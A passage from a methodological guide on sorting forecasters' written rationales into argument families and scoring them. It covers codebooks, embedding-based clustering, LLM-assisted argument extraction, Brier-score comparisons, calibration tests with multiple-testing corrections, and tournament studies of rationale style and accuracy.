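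Coders can only find patterns that are in the codebook, so the codebook needs an "other" category. In the study by Erata and colleagues, 3.6% of traces fell into this category. A much larger share would suggest that forecasters are using arguments the analyst did not foresee. The analyst can then add entries and recode the earlier rationales, but only before the question resolves.

### Embedding and clustering

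Clustering needs no list of patterns. An algorithm groups the rationales whose embeddings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, each a list of numbers, it is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The formula multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

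The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It places k centres among the texts, often at random.
2. It assigns each text to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its texts.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the assignments stop changing.

With k set to 3, k-means might divide the original six ceasefire rationales neatly into clusters about the list, the ammunition shortage and the leaders' speeches. The ninth rationale would lie between the list and ammunition clusters, and k-means would assign it to only one of them. Different starting centres can also produce different clusters.

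Hierarchical clustering starts with every text in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until the chosen number remains. It gives the same result each time, but the analyst must still choose how many clusters to keep.

Density clustering instead groups texts that lie in crowded regions. DBSCAN, an early version, joins texts in these regions if they are within a fixed distance of each other. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) decided against using it in *VecCISC* because small changes to that distance can greatly alter the clusters of language-model embeddings.

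HDBSCAN doesn't rely on a single distance. It first measures how crowded each text's surroundings are, using the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. It treats texts in sparse regions as further apart than they are, so that a few stray texts can't link two groups. It then starts with all the texts in one group and gradually lowers the distance at which it joins them, so the group breaks up. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that survive over the widest range of distances and labels the remaining texts as noise.

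The analyst sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. If the minimum for the ceasefire question were three, the rationales based on the list could form a cluster, while those about speeches or ammunition would probably count as noise. This is a serious drawback when a rare argument may turn out to be right.

The silhouette score measures how well the clusters separate. For each text, let a be its average distance from the other texts in its cluster, and b its average distance from the texts in the nearest other cluster. The score is:

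s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A text with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A score near 0 means the text lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. Analysts average the score over all texts, often to choose the number of clusters.

### Clusters that follow wording

A high silhouette score shows that texts fall into distinct groups, but the groups may differ in style rather than in argument. This happened in work by Petullo and colleagues, though style did no harm there. They wanted to save money when a model answers the same question many times, so they clustered the reasoning traces behind each answer and had a second model check only one trace per cluster.

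One question was which sport features in the 1996 film *Kingpin*. In all 20 traces with the correct answer, the reason was that the film's plot is about bowling. Hierarchical clustering still divided these traces into nine clusters, because the researchers had set that number. One cluster held five traces that summarised the plot, and another held five that also went through all ten answer options and rejected nine. An analyst who treated each cluster as an argument family would count nine arguments instead of one.

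Clusters can also hide differences. On a question about dinosaur research, Petullo and colleagues show a cluster of three traces, one of which turns into gibberish partway through. The traces were still grouped together because they begin in much the same way. A rationale that differed from its neighbours only in one sentence about monitors could likewise end up in their cluster.

Erata and colleagues tried to cluster 2,000 of their traces and found no clear groups. They represented each trace by its words and two-word phrases, with more weight on those that were rare in other traces, rather than by a neural embedding. They ran k-means with three to ten clusters. The best silhouette score was 0.088, with ten clusters, whereas they regard scores above 0.5 as typical of well-separated groups. The clusters grouped traces by stock phrases such as "high clause" and "setting true".

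Reasoning traces might still be clusterable despite this result. Word counts miss paraphrases that a neural embedding might recognise. The best score also came at the largest number of clusters the team tried, so a larger number might have done better. But the codebook results suggest that there may be no clear groups to find if a typical trace uses two strategies and most traces share one of them.

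Clustering sentences instead of whole texts, as *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* did, partly solves this. The ninth forecaster's sentence about the list could then join one cluster and the sentence about ammunition another. But a sentence on its own loses its context. For example, "They control few troops" could be about the commanders, the monitors or the government.

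### Extracting and merging single arguments

Language models can now do much of the work that once required trained analysts. Kim and colleagues used one to compare the arguments in their debate essays, and the same steps would work for rationales:

1. **Extract.** The model lists the separate arguments in each text, writing each as a full sentence. From the ninth rationale it might take the survival rate of past ceasefires, the ammunition shortage and the weakness of the commanders who reject the truce.
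2. **Compare.** For every pair of arguments on the same question, the model chooses one of four labels: equivalent, strong overlap, weak overlap or different.
3. **Group.** The analyst joins all arguments that are equivalent or overlap strongly. Each connected set becomes one family.

The extraction step worked well on essays. One of the researchers checked 30 of them and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 supporting arguments extracted were in the text, and that no important supporting argument was missing. Forecasting rationales are often much shorter and leave more unsaid, so the model would have to guess more often.

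Comparing arguments was harder. Two of the researchers each labelled the same 100 pairs using the four labels, and they agreed on 72% of pairs (a kappa of 0.61). They agreed more often, on 90% of pairs (a kappa of 0.80), about whether the two arguments substantially overlapped. On this simpler question, the model agreed with each researcher on 93% of pairs.

How similar two arguments must be to count as a match can change the results a great deal. When the study counted strong overlaps as matches, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments and 9.1% of AI models' had no match in other essays. If only equivalent arguments count, the figures rise to 94.9% and 60.6%. People still vary more than models, but an analyst could describe the same AI essays as almost uniform under the loose standard or mostly distinct under the strict one. A study of forecasts should therefore report its results under both.

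Grouping causes another problem, because similarity doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. Consider three arguments:

- Forty of fifty past ceasefires lasted 90 days.
- Ceasefires signed in winter usually last 90 days.
- Armies rarely attack in winter.

The middle argument overlaps with both of the others, so joining all the matches would put a base rate and a causal story in one family. Kim and colleagues found that when one argument was equivalent to two others, those two were equivalent to each other in only 67.3% of cases. With the looser standard, 29.3% of such chains joined two arguments that overlapped only weakly. Large families are therefore worth checking by hand. An analyst can also require each new member to match most of the family rather than just one argument in it.

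Comparing every pair is expensive because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of arguments. The supporting arguments from just 30 debates produced 294,765 pairs, which cost about $300 to compare. An analyst with many more arguments could use embeddings to find likely matches and ask the model to judge only those, but this might miss paraphrases whose embeddings are far apart.

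Once the matches are in place, an analyst may want to know whether one group of forecasters uses more varied arguments than another. A simple count of unmatched arguments is unfair to large groups, since an argument is more likely to have a match among 65 bots than among ten people. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate how many arguments would be unique in samples of equal size. If a group has n arguments, and argument i matches dᵢ of the others, the expected unique share in a sample of m is the average over all arguments of:

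C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. In the original ceasefire example, each of the four arguments based on the list matches three others, and the remaining two match none. In a sample of three, an argument based on the list has a C(2, 2) / C(5, 2) = 1/10 chance of being unique. The other two are always unique. The expected unique share is (4 × 0.1 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 40%.

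### Same topic, opposite conclusions

Two rationales can cite the same fact and reach opposite conclusions. One forecaster may argue that both armies are short of ammunition, so neither will attack before spring. Another may argue that both armies are short of ammunition, so one will soon attack to seize the other's depots. A clustering algorithm could easily group these rationales together because most of their words are the same.

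Kim and colleagues found that AI-written essays for and against allowing doping in sport both relied on the idea that the rich have better access to drugs. An essay in favour argued that current testing helps wealthy athletes, who can afford drugs that are hard to detect. An essay against argued that legal doping would help wealthy nations, which can afford better drugs. Across 26 debates, AI essays on opposite sides shared an average of 12.7% of their supporting arguments, compared with 6.5% for human essays.

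The model is instructed to treat main and supporting arguments differently. Main arguments that take opposing positions always count as different, and a shared topic is never enough for even a weak overlap. Supporting arguments can match even if the essays reach opposite conclusions, but only if the arguments make the same concrete point. A shared word such as "fairness" or "safety" is not enough.

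A forecasting analyst needs to record both the fact a forecaster cites and whether the forecaster thinks it makes the outcome more or less likely. Suppose one forecaster gives a truce an 85% chance of holding because of an ammunition shortage, and another gives it 30% for the same reason. If the truce holds, their Brier scores are about 0.02 and 0.49. An average score for "ammunition" would describe neither argument.

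Petullo and colleagues separated traces by answer before clustering them, which avoided mixing opposite conclusions. Forecasts are harder to divide this way because they are probabilities. A forecaster who gives the truce an 80% chance may still include arguments against it, as the ninth forecaster did. It makes more sense to separate the extracted arguments by whether they raise or lower the forecast, and then group the arguments on each side.

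### Comparing the four methods

| | Same argument if | Several families per rationale | Effect of topic and wording | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument maps | an analyst matches claims across maps | Yes | Small, since analysts rewrite the claims | 0.78 for drawing the map; matching not tested |
| Codebooks | both fit one written definition | Yes, if coders can mark more than one | Small if the definitions are specific | Kappa of 0.37 between two experts on the main strategy |
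| Clustering | the texts lie close together | Only after splitting the text | Large | Varies with the embedding, the settings and, for k-means, the starting centres |
| Extracting and merging | a judge finds substantial overlap | Yes | Moderate; depends on the instructions | Kappa of 0.80 between two people on whether arguments overlap |

The agreement figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different tasks on different texts. Judging whether two sentences make the same point is easier than picking the main strategy in a trace that has several. Repeatability also does not guarantee a correct grouping. For example, hierarchical clustering would produce the same nine groups of bowling explanations every time, even if those groups were wrong.

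Extracting and merging is probably the best starting point for finding argument families. It works with specific claims, allows a rationale to belong to several families, and requires no list in advance. Its results can supply the entries for a codebook, which takes less work to apply to thousands more rationales and is easier for another team to reuse. Maps are worth the extra work when it matters whether a forecaster relied on a claim or only mentioned it. Clustering is useful for finding near-duplicates and for a quick first look, but someone needs to read the clusters before treating them as families.

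### Arguments that nobody made

None of the nine ceasefire forecasters mentioned monitors. Clustering divides up the texts it receives, so it can't produce a cluster for an argument that appears in none of them. Extracting and merging has the same limitation. Either method could describe the forecasts accurately and still miss a consideration that every forecaster left out.

To find it, the analyst needs a list of possible arguments from somewhere else, preferably from before anyone reads the rationales. The list might come from specialists on ceasefires, reviews of earlier questions or a separate group of forecasters. The analyst then counts how many rationales contain each argument:

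| Possible argument | Rationales (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Survival rate of past ceasefires | 5 |
| Ammunition shortage | 2 |
| Falling number of shooting incidents | 2 |
| Leaders' public promises | 1 |
| Factions that reject the truce | 1 |
| Presence or absence of outside monitors | 0 |

Kim and colleagues similarly used the main arguments in human essays as a checklist for AI models. They asked each of five models for a varied set of essays, then counted how many of the distinct human arguments appeared. A typical model covered about half. All five together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

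An AI model can help draw up a list of arguments, but it is most likely to miss the unusual ones, which an analyst would most want to include. In a debate about restricting access to overcrowded national parks, one of the four human writers proposed higher entrance fees, but none of the five models did. In turn, the human writers all missed an argument that every model made, for putting preservation first through restricted access and reservation systems. A list drawn from both people and models would be more likely to include what either group overlooked.

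Another approach is to ask a language model directly which arguments are missing. Kim and colleagues gave a model the central arguments from 26 clusters of mostly AI-written text and asked it for recurring patterns and "notable absences". They used the recurring patterns in their analysis. Because they made only one request and had no human comparison set, their study is weak evidence that a model can reliably identify missing arguments.

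A zero in the table may also be due to chance. Suppose one forecaster in five would normally think of monitors, and all nine think independently. The probability that none mentions monitors is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With thirty forecasters it would be about 0.1%. This calculation is less reliable for a large group of bots with shared instructions, because their omissions are not independent.

Forecasters who leave a point out of a short rationale have not necessarily ignored it. They may have thought it obvious, or considered it and found it unimportant. The analyst can ask them, preferably after they have submitted their forecasts, because the question could change their minds.

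A long list will always contain some arguments that nobody used, and many of them will be irrelevant. To learn whether the lack of monitors mattered, the analyst should record, before any of the questions resolve, which ceasefires have monitors. If ceasefires without monitors then collapse much more often than the forecasts implied, the omission shown by the zero in the table is a likely cause of the error.

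## How an argument family is scored after resolution

When the questions resolve, the analyst has a probability, a set of arguments and an outcome for every rationale. The analyst can then score an argument family by comparing forecasters who used its argument with others who answered the same question without it. Another way is to check whether events that forecasters in the family called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time.

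### Users and non-users on the same question

Suppose forecasters who don't mention ammunition give a new truce a probability p of holding, while those who mention the shortage say p + d. The outcome o is 1 if the truce holds and 0 if it collapses. The gain from the argument is the non-users' Brier score minus the users' score:

(p − o)² − (p + d − o)² = 2d(o − p) − d²

If non-users say 40% and users say 60%, then p is 0.4 and d is 0.2. The gain is:

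- 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.04 = +0.20 if the truce holds
- 2 × 0.2 × (−0.4) − 0.04 = −0.20 if it collapses

The result of one question therefore raises or lowers the argument's score a lot, whether or not the argument was sound. Over many such questions, the average gain is positive if more than half the truces hold, because 50% is midway between the two forecasts.

Members of a group rarely give identical forecasts, so the analyst should score each forecast and then average the scores. This adds a term to the gain, equal to the variance of the non-users' forecasts minus the variance of the users' forecasts. Scoring each group's average forecast instead would favour the larger group, because averaging cancels out individual errors.

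The analyst should compare users with non-users within each question first, and only then average across questions. The invented scores below show why.

| | Users | Their average Brier score | Non-users | Their average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 8 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Hard question | 2 | 0.32 | 8 | 0.30 |
| All rationales pooled | 10 | 0.112 | 10 | 0.248 |

Users did 0.02 worse on each question but look 0.136 better in the pooled figures, because most of them answered the easy question. Differences between questions can be large in practice. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven AI models and attributed 85.2% of the variance in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model.

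Groups have to be compared only on questions that they all answered. In a 2024 tournament, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 40th among the bots but first when the comparison covered only questions that professional forecasters had also answered. One reason was that the bot had given a 1% chance to an event that happened, on a question the professionals had not answered.

An analyst may also want to know whether an argument helps on hard questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts questions by difficulty using only the forecasts. If the analyst instead called a question hard because the crowd scored badly on it once the outcome was known, almost any argument against the crowd's view would look good.

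Rare events need separate treatment because they barely affect an average Brier score. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), someone who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance but only 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. An argument that led to perfect forecasts on the 5% events would improve the score by 0.0475 per question, less than half the improvement from an argument that lowered the score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15.

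### Rationales with several arguments

Many rationales contain more than one argument, and some arguments tend to occur together. A regression can estimate the effect of each one while holding the others constant:

Bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + β₁A₁ᵢⱼ + β₂A₂ᵢⱼ + … + eᵢⱼ

Bᵢⱼ is forecaster j's Brier score on question i, and αᵢ is a question effect that accounts for the question's difficulty. Each A is 1 if the rationale contains that argument and 0 if it doesn't, and e is the part of the score the model doesn't explain. A negative β means rationales with the argument scored better.

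Suppose ten rationales on one question have these scores:

| Arguments in the rationale | Rationales | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.30 |
| List of past ceasefires only | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ammunition shortage only | 1 | 0.34 |
| Both | 4 | 0.24 |

The five forecasters who mentioned ammunition had a better average score (0.26) than the other five (0.28), but most of them had also used the list. The regression gives −0.10 for the list and +0.04 for ammunition, so among forecasters who were alike in their use of the list, mentioning ammunition went with worse scores.

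ForecastBench has used a similar model to compare forecasters who answer different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a regression with one effect for each question and one for each forecaster. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the resulting adjustment, which subtracts the question's estimated difficulty from the raw Brier score and adds the average difficulty. A score of 0.25 on a question with a difficulty of 0.30 becomes 0.10 if the average difficulty is 0.15.

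Forecaster effects also help score arguments. If the most talented forecasters favour base rates, base rates will look good even if they don't improve accuracy. With an effect for each forecaster, the regression compares each forecaster's results on questions where they used the argument with their results on questions where they didn't. Forecasters still choose when to use an argument, so a good coefficient doesn't prove that the argument caused the accuracy.

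### How many questions it takes

In *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), a simple bound shows how much luck affects a comparison of this kind. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions is at most:

δ / √N

In the example of 40% against 60%, δ is 0.2. If the users are exactly right and 60% of truces hold, their expected gain is δ², or 0.04 per question. Over 25 questions, the standard deviation of the average gain is also about 0.04, so luck could easily hide the gain. The expected gain reaches two standard deviations at about 100 questions, or about 400 questions if the argument moves forecasts by only 10 points.

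MacKay applies the same reasoning to a World Cup prediction contest that he won in 2010. By his rule of thumb, a winner over 64 matches needed a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. His lead was 0.002, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

### Testing a family's calibration

Calibration can be checked without any non-users. Suppose a family gives a 20% chance to each of 20 events. If the forecasts are sound, about four should happen. Nine do. The probability of nine or more is:

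P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 20

The sum is about 0.01. This one-sided test is suitable if the analyst suspected beforehand that the family's forecasts were too low.

Each question should count only once, however many rationales the family contributed to it, because they all share one outcome. The analyst can use the family's average probability on each question. If these averages vary, a rough test divides the excess of Yes answers by its standard deviation:

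z = Σ(oᵢ − qᵢ) / √Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the family's forecast on question i. For the 20 questions above, z is 5 / √3.2, or about 2.8. A normal distribution gives a probability of about 0.003, which is too small. With so few questions, simulating the outcomes from the forecasts is better.

A probability of 0.01 is weaker evidence against a family if the analyst tested many families. If 40 families were all sound and independent, the chance that at least one would produce a result this extreme is about 33%. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125, so nine Yes answers are not enough. It would take eleven, which have a probability of about 0.0006. Alternatively, the analyst can name one or two suspect families before resolution and test only those.

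Related questions weaken the evidence further. Metaculus once asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox by the same date. If the disease spread widely, many of the answers would be Yes, and if it stayed contained, most would be No.

Suppose the 20 questions come in four groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The same formula that gave the effective number of forecasters also works for questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, trace it to survey statistics, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. For each group it gives:

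5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7

The four groups therefore provide about as much information as seven independent questions. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for such groups, the probability of nine or more Yes answers rises from 1% to about 9%.

Analysts seldom know the correlation. Metaculus gives each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). Four groups of five would then count as 8.6 questions, not far from seven. Metaculus acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about weights.

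Some questions are related in ways that are hard to recognise. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A family of forecasts based on the wrong winner could miss on student loans, trade and foreign aid, all because of one event.

A family can also pass a calibration test and still be useless. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners became pope, not 10%. But the better-informed forecaster has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

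Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they do when forecasters ignore monitors and give all fifty ceasefires an 80% chance of holding. The analyst can find this mistake only by testing the ten truces without monitors separately. The forecasts imply that two of those ten will collapse, and if the forecasts are right, the probability of six or more collapsing is about 0.6%. Six collapses would be strong evidence of a mistake if the analyst had planned only this test, but not if this were the most striking result from 40 tests.

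### Arguments that everyone uses

If every forecaster relies on the same list, there are no non-users to compare them with. In the regression, the variable for the list is 1 for every rationale on the question, so its effect can't be separated from the question's difficulty. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) states that in experiments on the effects of a text, each version must have some chance of appearing, a general requirement known as positivity.

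The calibration test still works in this case. The alternative is to add an outside forecaster who doesn't use the argument, such as a specialist on ceasefires or a simple statistical model. If everyone in the tournament forecasts 80% and the outsider's forecast is 40%, the argument gains 0.32 when the truce holds and loses 0.48 when it collapses. The outsider must forecast at the same time as the others, without seeing their forecasts.

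A human outsider is not automatically an independent check on AI forecasters, because both may have the same blind spot. Spiro found that AI models and an earlier human crowd had similar biases across five topics. Using different evidence matters more than being human.

### A false premise, too much weight or bad luck

If the ammunition family does badly over many questions, the analyst can first look for a false premise, since that check doesn't depend on the outcomes. For example, the armies may have had plenty of ammunition, and the forecasters may have relied on an outdated report. The analyst should check each premise against sources that were available when the forecasters wrote.

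If the premise was true, forecasters may have given it too much weight. The gain formula can show how far they should have moved. If users had moved by a fraction w of the distance d, their total gain over many questions would have been largest at:

w = Σd(o − p) / Σd²

A value of w near 1 means that forecasters who used the argument gave it about the right weight. A value between 0 and 1 means that they moved in the right direction but too far, and zero or less means that they would have done better to ignore the argument. Suppose non-users give each truce a 40% chance of holding and users give it 60%. If half the truces hold, the best w is 0.5, because the argument justified a move only to 50%.

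This estimate is very imprecise when there are few questions. With ten such questions, its standard error is about 0.8, so a result of 0.5 is compatible with both a useless argument and a perfectly weighted one. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 0.25.

If the premise was true and the weight was reasonable, the remaining explanation for a poor score is bad luck. Bad luck should not persist on new, independent questions, so the best test is to keep the family unchanged and score it on those.

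People find it hard to allow for luck once they know the result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to rate medical decisions. Participants rated the same decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a good outcome than after a bad one, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. The difference was 0.64 even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

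Some AI models make a similar mistake. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models the record of a task in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh copy of the model then read the lesson along with both tools' full records. These copies chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead.

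Part of this may be a reasonable response to uncertainty, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has developed a fault. The effect was much smaller, though still present, when the record included a note that failures were independent. Only six of the 11 models showed the effect clearly.

### Hiding outcomes and freezing the groups

It is safer for coders to sort the rationales and judge their premises before the questions resolve, because telling them to ignore the outcome is not enough. When Nakayashiki added an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the models still chose the less reliable tool 7.5% of the time.

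For old questions, the analyst can remove the outcomes from the files, but coders may remember them. Karvetski and colleagues used a prompt that contains the question, the forecast, its date and the rationale, but not the outcome. One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. They didn't, and the training data of an AI model trained years later may well include that fact. Removing the forecast from the prompt would at least prevent the model from comparing it with the outcome.

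Freezing the argument families before scoring is especially important because the same texts can be grouped in many ways. An analyst who redraws a boundary after seeing the scores can usually find a plausible reason for it, even if the pattern in the scores is random.

When the outcomes are already available, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* recommends splitting the data at random. The analyst develops the categories on one part, then applies them once, without changes, to the other. With forecasts, the split should be by question rather than by rationale. If 30 rationales about one truce were divided between the two parts, they would all share the same outcome, so a category that scored well by chance in the first part could do so again in the second.

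If an AI model does the sorting, the analyst should freeze the model and the prompt as well. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By choosing among the models and a few versions of each prompt, a researcher could have found a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect.

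An analyst could still try several prompts and report the best result, even if newer models label texts more accurately. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to register their choices in advance and report every combination they tried. They also found that 100 human labels, used alone, protected against false positives better than very large numbers of AI labels.

A date on a file is easy to change, so a frozen grouping needs outside proof of when it was made. Nakayashiki put the study's 74 files in a public archive before the main experiment. He also recorded a digital fingerprint of them on the Bitcoin blockchain, so anyone can check that they haven't changed since. An analyst could do the same with a list of rationales and their families.

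### When to call something a shared blind spot

A badly scoring family is not necessarily a shared blind spot. Three conditions should hold:

- Most of the forecasters used the argument, or left out the same consideration.
- Their forecasts missed in the same direction on several independent questions, by more than chance would explain after allowing for the number of tests.
- A better argument was available when they made their forecasts.

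If only a few forecasters made the mistake, it was not shared. If the misses came from one event or went in both directions, they may have been bad luck. If nobody could have known better, the forecasters lacked information that didn't yet exist.

The ceasefire example could meet all three conditions. Suppose ten truces in separate wars have no monitors. All nine forecasters give each truce an 80% chance of holding, and none of them mentions monitors. Six of the truces collapse. The list that several forecasters used showed that only 4 of 10 earlier truces without monitors had held. Forecasting 40% each time would have given an average Brier score of 0.24 instead of 0.40.

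The condition about a better argument is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because after any surprise someone can find an old article that predicted it. The better argument should therefore come from a list the analyst drew up before resolution, and the analyst should score it on every question it applies to. If an argument implied that all fifty truces would collapse, it would be right about the ten that failed but would not help distinguish them from the others.

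### A small case from school mathematics

Parupudi's *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* is a small but complete example of grouping reasoning and scoring the groups, although it concerns school mathematics rather than forecasts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, attempted 1,000 word problems, writing out its steps, and got 849 right. Parupudi clustered the sentences from those steps with HDBSCAN and had another model name the clusters. The table shows some of the clusters with their correctness rates.

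| Cluster | Sentences | From correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating total cost of items | 26 | 100% |
| Sequential calculation steps | 22 | 100% |
| Calculating total costs or profits | 61 | 95.1% |
| Calculating current ages and differences | 13 | 46.2% |
| Substituting and simplifying equations | 11 | 27.3% |
| Calculating combinations with restrictions | 11 | 0% |

Parupudi concludes that the model had mastered some kinds of reasoning and failed completely at others. Each highlighted cluster differed from the overall rate of 84.9% at p < 0.05, but Parupudi mentions no correction for testing many clusters, which weakens this evidence. The cluster numbers go up to 172, so there were probably at least 170 clusters. With that many tests, about eight or nine would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

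With a Bonferroni correction, the significance threshold would be about 0.0003. If the overall success rate applied to every sentence independently, the probability of getting 22 out of 22 correct would be about 0.03, and 26 out of 26 about 0.01, so neither result would pass. Of the eight clusters the paper lists, only the three with 11 sentences would pass.

Dependence between sentences also matters most in those three clusters. A solution about pizza toppings may contain several sentences about combinations, all of which receive the same mark. If all 11 sentences in the 0% cluster came from two solutions, the evidence would be two wrong answers. At the overall failure rate of 15.1%, two solutions would both be wrong about 2% of the time. The paper counts sentences but not the solutions they came from, so readers can't tell how much independent evidence each cluster contains.

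A bigger limitation is that the model attempted each problem only once. Problems about restricted combinations may simply be hard, and a different line of reasoning might have failed on them too. With twenty attempts at each problem, Parupudi could have compared different approaches to the same problem, as an analyst compares forecasters who used an argument with those who didn't on the same question.

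### Whether the largest family is the most accurate

If larger families were usually more accurate, an analyst could identify the best argument before the outcome is known by counting the rationales in each family. Some evidence from mathematics and science supports this idea. In *The Path of Least Resistance*, Jindal, Akuthota and colleagues (2026) had AI models start each problem 51 times and clustered the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each attempt. They then finished the solutions and took a majority vote within each cluster. Across two models and five tests, the correlation between a cluster's size and its accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.90.

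Some of this correlation probably comes from the voting. If every solution had an independent 60% chance of being right, a cluster of one would be right 60% of the time, while the majority vote in a cluster of 21 would be right about 83% of the time. Larger clusters would then look more accurate even if their reasoning were no better. Jindal and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a solution's cluster revealed about whether the solution was correct. On school mathematics the figure never exceeded 0.18.

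They wanted to save computation by finishing only the solutions in the largest cluster. This usually gave about the same accuracy as finishing all of them, with roughly half the computation. The worst result was on a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, where one model's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 66.7%, which is three fewer problems solved.

The most common answer can be wrong even after many attempts. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on 45%. When the most common answer is wrong, more attempts make it more likely to win a majority vote.

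The same data suggest why popularity is a better guide in mathematics than in forecasting. The right answer had a majority of the attempts on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, it was the most common answer with less than half the attempts, because the wrong answers were scattered among many alternatives. Wrong answers can't scatter this way on a yes-or-no question, because all the forecasters who are wrong give the same answer.

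Forecasting arguments also become popular for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Many forecasters may use the same list of past ceasefires because it is the first result in a search, or 65 bots may share an instruction to favour the status quo. The most valuable argument may rest on a fact that only one forecaster has noticed, so its family would start with a single member.

An analyst could test the idea on forecasts by correlating each family's share of the rationales on a question with the family's average Brier gain. The analyst should calculate that gain from individual members' scores, so that large families don't benefit from averaging their members' forecasts.

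## Tournament studies linking written reasoning to accuracy

Researchers have compared tens of thousands of written rationales with the accuracy of the forecasters who wrote them, and the results show how much a rationale's style can reveal about a forecast. Three of the four main studies use data from the same tournament, which the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, so they do not independently confirm one another.

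### Topics and word counts

Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, studied forecasters who worked in teams and could read each other's explanations. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and treats each text as a mixture of them. They chose 45 topics. One contained words about teammates, such as "thank" and "team". Two others contained words about analysis, one about searching for information and the other about probability.

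The top teams consisted of people who had been in the most accurate 2% the year before. In 8,662 explanations from these teams, neither teamwork nor analysis alone was associated with better accuracy, but the combination was. The evidence is fairly weak, because one of the two combinations was significant at the usual 5% level and the other only at the 10% level, and neither pattern appeared in ordinary teams.

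Horowitz and colleagues also removed every word that appeared on fewer than ten questions, because they wanted patterns common across questions. An analyst looking for argument families would need to keep those words. The most important word in the ceasefire example, "monitors", might appear on only a few questions.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They ranked 2,284 forecasters by accuracy and compared the texts of the top 500 with those of the bottom 500. The top group wrote longer rationales (69 words and punctuation marks, against 47), expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and used less emotional language. The top group also wrote more about the past, while the bottom group wrote more about the present and future.

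A program that used only the texts could tell a top-500 forecaster from a bottom-500 one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" counted in a forecaster's favour, and "there will be" counted against. Leaving out the forecasters in the middle made this task easier. When Zong and colleagues compared the top 1,000 with the bottom 1,000, which included nearly everybody, the best program was right 65% of the time.

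### Comparison classes and opposing arguments

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) began with two habits that psychologists already thought useful, rather than with word counts, which require no theory of good forecasting. The habits are using a comparison class and dialectical complexity, which means weighing considerations that pull in opposite directions, often with the word "however". Its counterpart, elaborative complexity, means adding further reasons for the same conclusion, often with "moreover".

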